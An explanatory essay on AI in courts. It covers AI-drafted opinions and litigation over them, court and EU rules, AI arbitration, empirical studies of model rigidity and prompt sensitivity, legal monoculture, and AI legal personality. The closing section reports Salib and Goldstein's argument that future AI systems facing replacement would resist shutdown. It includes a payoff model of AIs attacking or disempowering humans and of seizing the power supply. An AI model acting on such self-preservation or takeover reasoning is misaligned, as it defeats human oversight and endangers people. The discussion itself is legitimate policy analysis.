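Some courts are also less tolerant than the Supreme Court was. In Massachusetts, *Cormier v. Carty* calls for stricter review of findings that lack a "badge of personal analysis" by the judge. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states went further in *Bright v. Westmoreland* (2004). It sent a case back for the trial judge to reconsider because he had adopted the winning side's proposed opinion almost verbatim. Nygaard explained that an opinion is a judge's core work and shows the parties that the judge has grappled with their arguments. An AI-written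 opinion seems open to the same criticism, provided that the losing side can prove an AI wrote it.

In a 2025 Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had prepared, and the order relied on two cases that did not exist. The state's Court of Appeals suspected that AI had invented them and fined the lawyer $2,500. It threw out the order because of the false citations, not because someone other than the judge had written it.

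### Phillips v. Parlade and a wholly delegated decision

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family case, sued the state judge, Mari Parlade, in federal court. She had issued a single document denying five of his motions on the ground that they lacked the required heading "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, Phillips claimed that his motions had the heading, but not in capitals. He took the mistake as proof that an AI had read the motions and that Parlade had not checked its work.

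This is weak evidence, because a hurried clerk or an ordinary word search could have made the same mistake. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the suit is at least his tenth in federal court over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, and none of them has been successful.

American judges have absolute immunity from damages suits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. The immunity does not cover nonjudicial acts or acts taken in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips relied on both exceptions, arguing that if Parlade had left the whole decision to AI, "without any discretionary human thought", she had performed no judicial act, and that she had no jurisdiction to delegate her duties in this way.

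Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case on August 12, 2026. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026), Navarro considered what kind of act Parlade performed, not how Parlade performed it. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute was about a case before Parlade, and Phillips had cited no authority showing that she clearly lacked jurisdiction. Parlade was therefore immune even if everything Phillips alleged about AI was true.

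Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman notes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies* that no fact in the decision supports the claim that she did. Navarro also did not hold that judges may delegate their decisions. Immunity protects judges even when they act maliciously, so a judge's immunity for an act does not mean the act is allowed. The decision is a single trial court's ruling and does not bind other courts.

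*La Buy v. Howes Leather Co.*, a 1957 Supreme Court case, suggests that such delegation would be improper. A federal judge with a crowded docket had sent two complicated antitrust cases to an outside "master" for trial. The Court upheld an order that made the judge take them back, calling the referral "little less than an abdication of the judicial function". Secretly letting an AI decide a case would be worse, because the parties in *La Buy* knew about the master and could challenge the master's report.

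The order in *La Buy* was a writ of mandamus, which a higher court uses to direct a judge to do something or to stop. In his Reason article, the law professor Eugene Volokh lists mandamus among the remedies that *Phillips* leaves open, along with an ordinary appeal and state disciplinary proceedings.

An appeal can correct a wrong result, but it seldom reveals how the judge reached it. In *Morgan*, the Supreme Court barred litigants from probing how officials make up their minds, reasoning that nobody may question judges that way either. Disciplinary bodies can find out more easily because they can question the judge. The American Bar Association's model code gives them grounds to ask, because it requires judges to decide the cases assigned to them and to supervise their staff. But discipline does not change the result for the litigant, and the federal complaints system rejects complaints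 that are really about the merits of a ruling.

A litigant who can prove that a judge used AI to write a judgment can get it overturned. In 2025 a judge in Esquel, Argentina, convicted a man in a judgment that still contained a chatbot's remark that the text was ready to copy and paste. That October an appeals court annulled the conviction because nobody could tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own, and it ordered a new trial before a different judge. If the judge had deleted the remark, the defence would probably have had no grounds to challenge the use of AI.

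### How court rules differ

England and Wales rely on approved tools and the judge's personal responsibility. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated October 9, 2026 and issued by Birss as lead judge for AI, commits the courts to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". The statement bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Judges must verify and approve any AI-generated material, and may use only approved tools with web access switched off. English judges usually need not explain how they prepared a judgment, so a litigant will rarely learn whether the judge complied.

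In June 2026, the British government announced trials of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. Scottish Legal News reports that the assistants would summarise documents, research precedents and identify cases that are ready for trial. The Ministry of Justice says they will play no part in decisions. But an assistant that selects precedents can influence a decision, and the judiciary's own 2025 guidance does not recommend AI for legal research.

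California has let AI do work closer to the ruling itself. *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that two of the state's largest courts have been testing a tool that can draft orders as well as research reports. The Los Angeles court began its pilot in February 2026. By June, judges had mostly used the tool in civil cases, but documents suggested it might be extended to criminal cases. Litigants will not know whether it is being used to review their case. A binding California rule requires courts to adopt policies on generative AI, but it does not cover judges' work in deciding cases. An advisory standard covers that work, and recommends only that judges consider disclosing their use of AI.

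The European Union's AI Act regulates the software and those who use it. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Such systems must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements do not cover purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. They may also not cover a general chatbot that a judge uses without permission, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose.

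The Act's preamble adds that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". But the preamble is not binding, and nothing in the Act voids a judgment because the judge ignored it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Chinese courts use AI at more stages of a case than courts in Brazil and the United States, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026). In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court called for AI to recommend similar cases, help draft judgments and warn when a judgment departs from the usual pattern. A court in Shenzhen introduced a system in 2024 that covers 85 steps in handling a case. But the 2022 policy forbids AI to decide in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. India's chief justice, Surya Kant, described the same limit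 when discussing his country's draft court regulations, according to The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026).

The Chinese rule on decisions is about as strict on paper as the English one, but the Chinese system also issues warnings about unusual rulings. A judge who expects the software to report such a ruling to superiors has a reason to give the usual one. The judge keeps formal authority, but the court leaders who set up the system and choose what it flags gain influence over the decision.

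### Arbitration by agreement

People who want an AI to decide their dispute have more freedom outside the public courts. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept the decision of someone they have chosen, and courts enforce it. The US Federal Arbitration Act does not expressly require an arbitrator to be human, and it requires courts to follow the method of appointment in the parties' contract. Two American companies could therefore probably appoint an AI system as arbitrator, although a court might still find that the Act implicitly requires a person. Dutch law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, as does French law for domestic arbitration.

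The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued only on paper. The system analyses the claims and drafts the award, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and signs it. Justice N. V. Anjaria of India's Supreme Court said AI can be part of the arbitration process "but cannot be the decision-maker", according to IANS's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026).

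Mistakes are harder to correct in arbitration than in court. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, American courts can set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, evident partiality or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties gave, but not for an ordinary legal error. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) that parties relying on the Act cannot agree to wider review. Someone who was promised a human arbitrator and got an AI's decision could argue that the arbitrator exceeded those powers. If both sides had agreed to an AI, the loser could argue little except that it was biased, for instance because its developer had business ties with the other side.

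Agreement also carries more weight between two building firms than between a bank and a customer who clicked "accept". American companies routinely put arbitration clauses in their standard contracts, and courts usually enforce them. A company that also chose the AI system would gain influence over how its customers' rights are applied. A single award binds only the parties and sets no precedent for courts. But if the company sent every dispute to the same model, that model's interpretation of a consumer protection statute would apply to all those customers' disputes, and a public court might never consider whether it was right.

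### Is a persuasive opinion enough?

In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that people should accept AI judges if they write good enough opinions, regardless of how they produce them. He proposes a competition in which an AI and perhaps ten human judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts, such as retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The AI passes if it persuades the panel at least as often as the average human competitor. The competitors should be typical candidates for the job, so an AI candidate for the Supreme Court must match experienced appeals judges.

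Volokh uses persuasiveness as the test because people disagree about which rulings are correct or wise, and no outside measure can settle the disagreement. A panel member who is persuaded by an opinion has concluded that its result is right. The AI would also decide cases by persuasiveness, writing the best opinion it could for each possible result and choosing the one it estimated to be most persuasive. If its best opinion for a tenant scored 0.8 and its best for the landlord 0.6, the tenant would win. The AI's ability to find facts would need a different test, using recorded testimony in which some witnesses lie and others are mistaken.

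The AI would start by drafting opinions for judges, and courts would let it decide cases once judges were consistently adopting its drafts. Volokh accepts that this second step would probably require changes to the federal and state constitutions. The transfer of authority would therefore be public, and voters or their representatives could refuse it.

The earlier stage, in which AI writes drafts for judges to sign, needs no such consent, but it could produce misleading evidence for promoting the AI. Judges might adopt every draft because the drafts are excellent, or because automation bias has led them to stop checking. Volokh's blind panel would help distinguish these explanations, but only if courts ran the competition instead of just counting signed drafts.

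More persuasive writing can also be less accurate. In the British experiments on political persuasion, instructions to use facts made a newer version of GPT-4o more persuasive and less accurate. Volokh replies that retired judges have decades of practice in resisting manipulation, and they could certainly check citations better than most survey participants. But an AI that can write a convincing opinion for either side also weakens the test. If the opinion for the tenant scores 0.81 and the one for the landlord scores 0.80, the result depends on a tiny difference in advocacy that has little to do with who deserves to win.

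Other critics hold that a judgment must be a person's own, however well a machine can imitate it. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), which covered Volokh's argument, reported that experts were already divided over whether perfect imitation would be enough, given that AI does not think like a person. In Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, calls judging a fundamentally human role.

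Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson made the objection more precise in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, anyone who judges others should be someone who could also be judged. A human judge who sends someone to prison lives under the same criminal law and could one day be tried under it. Experiments that give models and human judges the same cases cannot answer this objection, because it would apply even if the AI's rulings were better.

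Volokh told an audience at Stanford that it is hard to justify preferring judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product". His argument is strong in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, where both sides mainly want a cheap and correct answer, but weaker in criminal sentencing, where many people would want someone to take responsibility for the punishment. Official rules in England, Colombia, India and China reserve the decision for a human judge, as Volokh's critics would want. Appeals work more as Volokh would like, because the higher court reads the opinion and rarely asks who or what did the reasoning.

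## How AI interpretation could change what the law means

Courts can change what a law means without changing its text. When a statute is unclear, a judge has to choose a meaning, and an appeals court's choice binds every court below it. Suppose the clinic that opens four days a week argues that it is also "open" on a fifth day because a nurse answers the telephone. If a federal appeals court agrees, clinics across several states can keep their grants, and lawyers will soon cite the ruling in disputes about other statutes that use the word.

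A legislature can overrule a court's interpretation of a statute by amending the statute, but it often leaves the interpretation alone. In 1922 the U.S. Supreme Court held that professional baseball was not interstate commerce, which put it outside federal antitrust law. In 1972 the Court called the exemption an anomaly but kept it and left any correction to Congress. Congress acted only in 1998, and only on the employment of major-league players. Constitutional rulings are even harder to undo because, as Coan and Surden point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, that takes a later court decision or a constitutional amendment. An AI system that affects how judges read a text could therefore have a lasting influence on the law, even if judges sign every ruling.

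### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

The best evidence on how AI and human interpretation differ comes from Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher. They gave language models the cases from two experiments that other scholars had run on American federal judges.

The first case was a simulated appeal by a senior military official convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that the official's help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, had given each of 31 judges one of four versions of the case. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.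 Each version also included one of two real precedents, either one that required specific direction and so favoured reversal, or one that did not require it and so favoured upholding the conviction.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, decide each version 25 times. The full file was too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent.

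The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but their rates of upholding the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The precedent significantly changed GPT-4o's rulings, but the defendant's character did not. GPT-4o and the judges disagreed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the judges did. In the other three versions, their rates were within 16 percentage points of each other. The rulings of 91 law students who had decided the same case were much closer to GPT-4o's than to the judges'.

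None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a model trained on judicial opinions would have little chance to learn that sympathy affects rulings. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, its response mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but still treated it as irrelevant. They also asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, and its predictions were 18 for three of the versions and 17 for the fourth.

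With 31 judges spread over four versions, a few unusual judges could have affected the result. The precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who disregarded one was not necessarily disobeying the law.

The second case was more ordinary. Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide only which state's law applies.

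The experiment's designers counted a decision as following the law if it matched the answer they had fixed in advance. Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires them to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others had to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard has courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all.

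In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-5 decide each version 25 times. It gave the designated answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran then tried seven other models.

| Decision-maker | Released | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 92% |
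| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 90% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | – | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 50% |

Sympathy for one friend or the other did not significantly affect the decisions of the judges or any of the models. The judges seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% of them applied Kansas law, whereas 46% would have if they had all given the designated answers.

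The 52% figure understates how closely the judges followed the law. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since the materials gave judges several reasons to look beyond the friends' home state. One judge, for example, chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and all the medical treatment had been there. If the four versions under each state's law are weighted equally, the judges gave the designated answer about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. GPT-5 still did better than the judges under the rule, but by 23 points instead of 48.

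### Whether strict rule-following is good judging

Posner and Saran leave open whether a model that never departs from the formal law is a better or worse judge than a human. Legal realists, who study how judges actually decide, have long argued that judges bend rules for moral and practical reasons, and that the law develops partly because they do. Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote the claim, from an earlier version of the first study, that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength".

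The judges took part in the experiment in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial, and the supreme courts of 14 states have now rejected caps of this kind. The judges' reluctance to apply the cap, which counted as error in the experiment, was therefore close to a view that many courts were turning into law. If AI systems drafted rulings that applied every cap without hesitation, those caps might last longer, even though each ruling would be correct when a judge signed it.

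Many judges and scholars would welcome that. They think judges should apply the rules and leave legislators to fix bad ones. People can also plan their affairs more easily when courts are predictable. But legislators often don't fix bad rules, which weakens this position.

Posner gave further reasons for doubt in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* A model can give plausible legal reasons for a decision, but they may not be what led to it. Models also learn from the "official story" in judicial opinions, which often leaves out what influenced the judge. For a case that could go either way, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin". In the blog post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Claude summarized the first study, by Posner and Saran, and suggested that AI could be valuable where strict application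 of rules is desirable. The two researchers added in brackets that they doubt there are many such cases.

A larger study found the same rigidity in models from three companies. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, using about 50,000 decisions in six short hypothetical cases. The human participants balanced the legal rule against fairness. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

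In this study, the instruction determined the choice between law and fairness. A judge normally makes that choice case by case and can defend it in an opinion. If a court gave every judge the same AI tool, whoever wrote the standing instructions could make that choice for thousands of cases at once, and litigants might never see the wording.

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. Consistency is usually good in a court, because two people with the same case should get the same result. But disagreement between judges draws attention to difficult questions. When two federal appeals courts read a statute differently, the Supreme Court has a reason to take up the question and consider both readings.

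### Asking a model what a word means

Judges have already used AI models to interpret legal texts. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a family had sued a contractor over a child's injuries on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. The contractor's insurance covered "landscaping", so Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked AI models for the ordinary meaning of that word. He found the answers helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds. In *U.S. v. Deleon*, he asked models what "physically restrained" means, because the court had to decide whether the phrase covers threatening someone with a gun.

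Newsom described both experiments in concurrences, separate opinions that bind nobody, but they have attracted a lot of attention. Kieffaber (2025) calls the first one law's "Deep Blue moment", after the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. American judges often read a text as an ordinary speaker of English would, traditionally relying on dictionaries and their own sense of the language. Newsom reasoned that models train on everything from novels to comment threads, so they can predict how ordinary people use words. He was more cautious in the second case and suggested that models might serve as an "auxiliary" alongside dictionaries.

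Critics answer that a model's reply depends on its training data, its developer and the wording of the question. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen object to treating such replies as empirical evidence of what a text means. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) argue that a model probably repeats what people have written about words, in dictionaries or online discussions, rather than working out a meaning from how people use them. If so, the replies Newsom received were closer to a blend of dictionaries than to a survey of English speakers.

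Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes that more than 1,300 Americans had already judged. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers sudden flows of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

Developers can change how a model interprets insurance policies when they train it to follow instructions. Before this training, one of Meta's Llama models classified the policyholder as covered in 80 of the 138 disputes. Afterwards, it did so in none. For a Google model, the number rose from 39 to 131. In 84 of the disputes, most people thought the policyholder was covered. The developers were presumably not thinking about insurance, so nobody chose these large shifts in interpretation.

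The researchers also asked the models about each dispute in nine ways, for instance by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", or by asking whether the model agreed that the policyholder was not covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same answer every time. Some of the questions would confuse people too, such as whether they disagree that someone is not covered. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent in only a third of the combinations. A judge or lawyer who wanted a particular answer could keep rewording the question until a model gave it, which the study calls "prompt shopping".

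Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five interpretive questions and found that models' answers depended heavily on the phrasing. Brandon Waldon and co-authors used two scenarios to show how easily small edits to a prompt could change the result. Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions behind the Supreme Court's recent rulings on abortion and affirmative action. Both models reversed their answers every time the researchers presented a standard counterargument that a first-year law student could have made. Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", which holds that a model cannot remove value choices from constitutional interpretation but can move them from the judge's opinion to the wording of the prompt.

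These findings seem to contradict GPT-5's perfect score, but the models and tasks were different. GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from March 2024, and most of the other models that Purushothama and colleagues tested were small, with little training beyond the basics. GPT-5 reasons in steps before it answers, and its results did not change when Posner and Saran reworded its instructions. The car accident case also came with briefs and precedents that pointed to an answer, whereas whether a trampoline is landscaping depends on the meaning of a single word, and people disagree about such questions too.

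Newer models can still disagree with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports a test of five models on whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. The models' advice differed enormously across 158,388 decisions. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1, also from August 2025, did so 3.9% of the time. The models were giving advice rather than interpreting a text, but the results suggest that equally modern models can consistently favor opposite answers, so a court that buys one would also get its view of contracts.

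Better software could reduce some of these problems. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that interface design shapes how judges use a model's answers. A tool could, for example, ask the model each question in several wordings and show the judge where the answers differ. This would reveal answers that change with the wording, but not errors that the model repeats in every version.

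### One model in many courts

Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which many legal texts and decisions reflect the tendencies of the same few AI models. A quirk in one model can spread to every court, agency and law firm that uses it, so their decisions may share the same mistake even though they look independent.

A small tendency affects far more cases when many judges follow the same model. Suppose 500 judges each decide 100 close insurance cases a year, and insurers and policyholders would each win half of them. If one judge tends to read "sudden" too narrowly, and this turns 2% of that judge's close cases from wins for the policyholder into wins for the insurer, two cases change each year. If all 500 judges follow the advice of a model with the same tendency, 1,000 of the 50,000 cases change.

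Human judges have habits too, but these vary from judge to judge. If each of the 500 judges had a 2% tilt that was equally likely to favour either side, they would also change 1,000 results a year. Most of these changes would cancel out, typically leaving one side with a net advantage of about 45 cases, whereas the shared model would change all 1,000 in the insurers' favour.

Appeals would also catch fewer errors. An appeals court that reads "sudden" in the usual way can correct a judge who reads it narrowly, but one that consults the same model as the judge may find the narrow reading natural and turn it into precedent. If one in 50 of the changed cases led to a published appellate opinion, the narrow reading would gain 20 new precedents a year. After a few years, even judges who used no AI would have to follow them.

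The error would be easy to miss. If insurers won 52 of one judge's 100 cases instead of 50, the difference could easily be due to chance. Over 50,000 cases, a rise from 50% to 52% would stand out, but only to someone who knew what the rate would have been without the model, and insurers could say that policyholders had brought weaker claims.

GPT-4.1 had a much stronger tendency of this kind. In the car accident experiment, it applied the law of the friends' home state every time, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Successive OpenAI models scored 90%, 50% and 100% on this test over about 15 months. A court system that had always relied on the newest OpenAI model would have changed its approach to Wyoming's rule twice, with no new statute or precedent, only because the vendor had updated its model.

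There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect than this. Most of the federal judges in the Northwestern survey used AI less than once a week, if at all. A judge who has already formed a view, or who checks a second company's model, will not follow every suggestion. Some uniformity is also desirable, and courts already create it deliberately, since one Supreme Court ruling can change the result of every similar case in the country. But the Supreme Court publishes reasons for its reading, which lawyers can attack in the next case, while a model's tendency comes with no published reasons and lawyers may not know it exists.

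As with drafting, the developer gains influence over the courts if it chose the model's tendency, but the shifts in the insurance test were probably unintended effects of training.

### Choosing the cases that make precedent

Judges interpret the law only in the cases that reach them, so the people who bring and settle cases also affect what the law comes to mean. Most disputes settle, and a settlement sets no precedent. In *Hyperlaw*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues that AI will make lawsuits cheaper and settlements less common.

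Thompson uses the example of Quincy, who buys a used van from Genevieve and sues her when it breaks down. Suppose the claim is worth $10,000 and a trial would cost each of them $3,000. Quincy thinks he has a 70% chance of winning, so he expects a trial to net him $4,000 ($7,000 minus his costs). Genevieve thinks his chance is 50%, so she expects a trial to cost her $8,000. Both would therefore prefer a settlement between those two figures to a trial. If AI cuts the cost of a trial to $500 each, Quincy will want at least $6,500 and Genevieve will pay at most $5,500, so they go to court.

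More trials lead to more appeals, which give courts more chances to change precedent. Thompson expects the biggest effect in tort law, which covers accidents and other wrongs between people who often have no contract. Courts took decades to adapt the law to railways, but they might settle the rules for driverless cars in ten years or less. Contract law could change faster or slower, because AI also makes it cheaper to write detailed contracts that prevent disputes. Courts may slow these changes by raising filing fees or tightening the rules on who can sue.

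The choice of cases can favour some litigants, though faster change does not by itself favour anyone. In a 1974 article on why the "haves" come out ahead, the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurers and lenders, who go constantly. A one-shotter wants to win the case, while a repeat player can afford to lose money on one case to get a better rule for the next hundred. The repeat player therefore settles cases that might produce a bad precedent and fights those that might produce a good one.

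A lender might face 400 claims a year, each for $3,000, from borrowers who argue that one of its fees is illegal "interest" under a state law. It could pay 395 of them in full, for about $1.2 million, and take the other five to court, choosing borrowers with weak facts and poor lawyers. If an appeals court rules that the fee is not interest, the ruling changes what "interest" means in the state's lending law. The lender then saves about $1.2 million a year and recovers the cost of the settlements within the first year.

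All of this is legal, and civil rights lawyers also used carefully chosen cases to end school segregation in the United States. Studying every claim to find the best five takes skilled labour, which has limited the strategy. AI could study all 400 claims, compare them with past rulings in each court and draft the briefs. If the lender knew that judges consulted a particular model, it could also test its arguments on that model before filing and keep the wording that worked best.

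Cheap legal work would help borrowers as well. A borrower who could never afford a lawyer for a $3,000 claim might be able to take it through an appeal, and a consumer group could use the same software to find the borrower with the strongest facts. The lender would have less control over which case reached the appeals court first. But it could still offer that borrower the full $3,000, or even $10,000, to avoid a bad precedent, and most people would take the money because they would get nothing extra from a good one. An advocacy group can get around this by finding someone with a real claim who cares enough about the rule to refuse. It still needs such a person, because an AI system cannot bring the case in its own name.

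## Legal personality and the right to sue for AI systems

An AI system cannot sue because the law treats it as property. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that wherever the law has settled the matter, it classifies AI systems as objects, which have no rights or duties. Legislatures could change this, and some scholars want them to.

### Four meanings of "AI rights"

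The term "AI rights" can refer to any of four things. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name. Private-law rights include the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Political rights include the rights to speak freely, spend money on campaigns and vote. The law often recognizes some of these without the others.

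| | Moral status | Legal personality | Private-law rights | Political rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | No, on most views | Yes | Yes | Speech and spending, but no vote |
| Ship | No | No | No | No |
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Disputed | Yes | Yes, through guardians | No |
| Chimpanzee | Yes, on most views | No | No | No |
| Child | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly through adults | Speech, but no vote |

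A creditor can sue a ship by name, as if it were a legal person, and have a court sell it, but the ship gains no rights from this. As Alexander and colleagues explain, naming a thing in a lawsuit lets a court bind owners who are absent or unknown, as when the United States sued 422 casks of wine in 1828. Animals are in nearly the opposite position. Cruelty laws protect a chimpanzee's welfare by imposing duties on people, but the chimpanzee can't own anything or sue anyone.

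### How a river goes to court

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. In American federal courts, claimants must show that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Legal personality alone does not give a claimant standing, so a company cannot sue over a stranger's broken leg. Someone who has a claim but cannot manage a lawsuit, such as a small child, sues through a guardian.

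New Zealand used a similar arrangement for the Whanganui River, which its Māori communities regard as a living being that nobody can own. In 2017 Parliament passed the Te Awa Tupua Act, which declares the river a legal person and appoints two people to act in its name, one chosen by the tribes and one by the government. They can go to court over pollution without proving that it harmed them personally. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person is an organisation of people with duties towards the river, rather than the water itself.

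The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group, asked a court to recognise a chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person. Tommy's owner kept him in a cage in New York State, and the group sought habeas corpus, an order that courts use to free people from unlawful detention. A state appeals court refused in 2014. *Law-Following AI* quotes the court's reasoning that chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties". Tommy had lawyers willing to represent him, but he had no legal right for them to assert. The court's reasoning would be weaker against an AI system that could understand and obey the law, although a court could find other reasons to refuse.

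It is also unclear who would speak for an AI system. The Whanganui tribes had lived with their river for centuries, but a new AI system has no such obvious guardians. If its developer took the role, the company could use the system as a second litigant to pursue its own interests. Unlike a river, an AI system could instruct a lawyer itself, but its instructions might still reflect goals the developer had trained into it.

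### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose protecting people by giving advanced AI systems private-law rights. Their argument concerns future systems that can carry out long plans, have goals somewhat different from ours, and are strong enough to threaten humanity but too weak to win a conflict without heavy losses. It does not depend on whether these systems are conscious.

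Salib and Goldstein's first premise is that current law gives each side a reason to strike first. If a company's goals overlap by 40% with those of one AI system and by 80% with those of another, the company will want to replace the first with the second. The first system has a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals once switched off. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with illustrative payoffs, where "attack" means trying to destroy the other side or permanently disempower it.

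| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

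The second premise is that two obvious remedies would fail. Threatening to punish AI systems that break the law does little if they already expect people to shut them down. Giving them a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would harm people about as much as it helped the AI systems, so the systems would doubt that people would respect it for long.

Such a right also works only for some payoffs. In the model, humans who have the upper hand must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. The AI must get more than 1,000, or it would do better to fight. A total of 5,000 can meet both conditions, for instance if humans keep 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500, but a total of 3,999 cannot, however it is divided.

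The third premise is that trade makes both sides better off. An AI system might supply a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power. Courts can enforce many small contracts, but they could not enforce a contract in which the two sides agree not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. AI systems would also need property rights to keep what they earn, and the right to sue for harm so that nobody could extort better terms by threatening to destroy them.

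Suppose trade raised the value of peace from 3,000 to 8,000 for each side. Each side would then gain more from peace than from attacking a peaceful partner, which yields 5,000. Fighting back would still be the best response to an attack, so each side would also need confidence that the other wanted peace. Salib and Goldstein think enforceable rights would help create this confidence.

The argument works only if people still have something worth selling when AI systems are better at everything. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that time is worth $500, so she saves money by paying an accountant $300. An AI system might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing power for something more valuable. This could work if the AI is short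 of chips, which people don't need to survive. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy, which people do need, would gain more by seizing the power supply.

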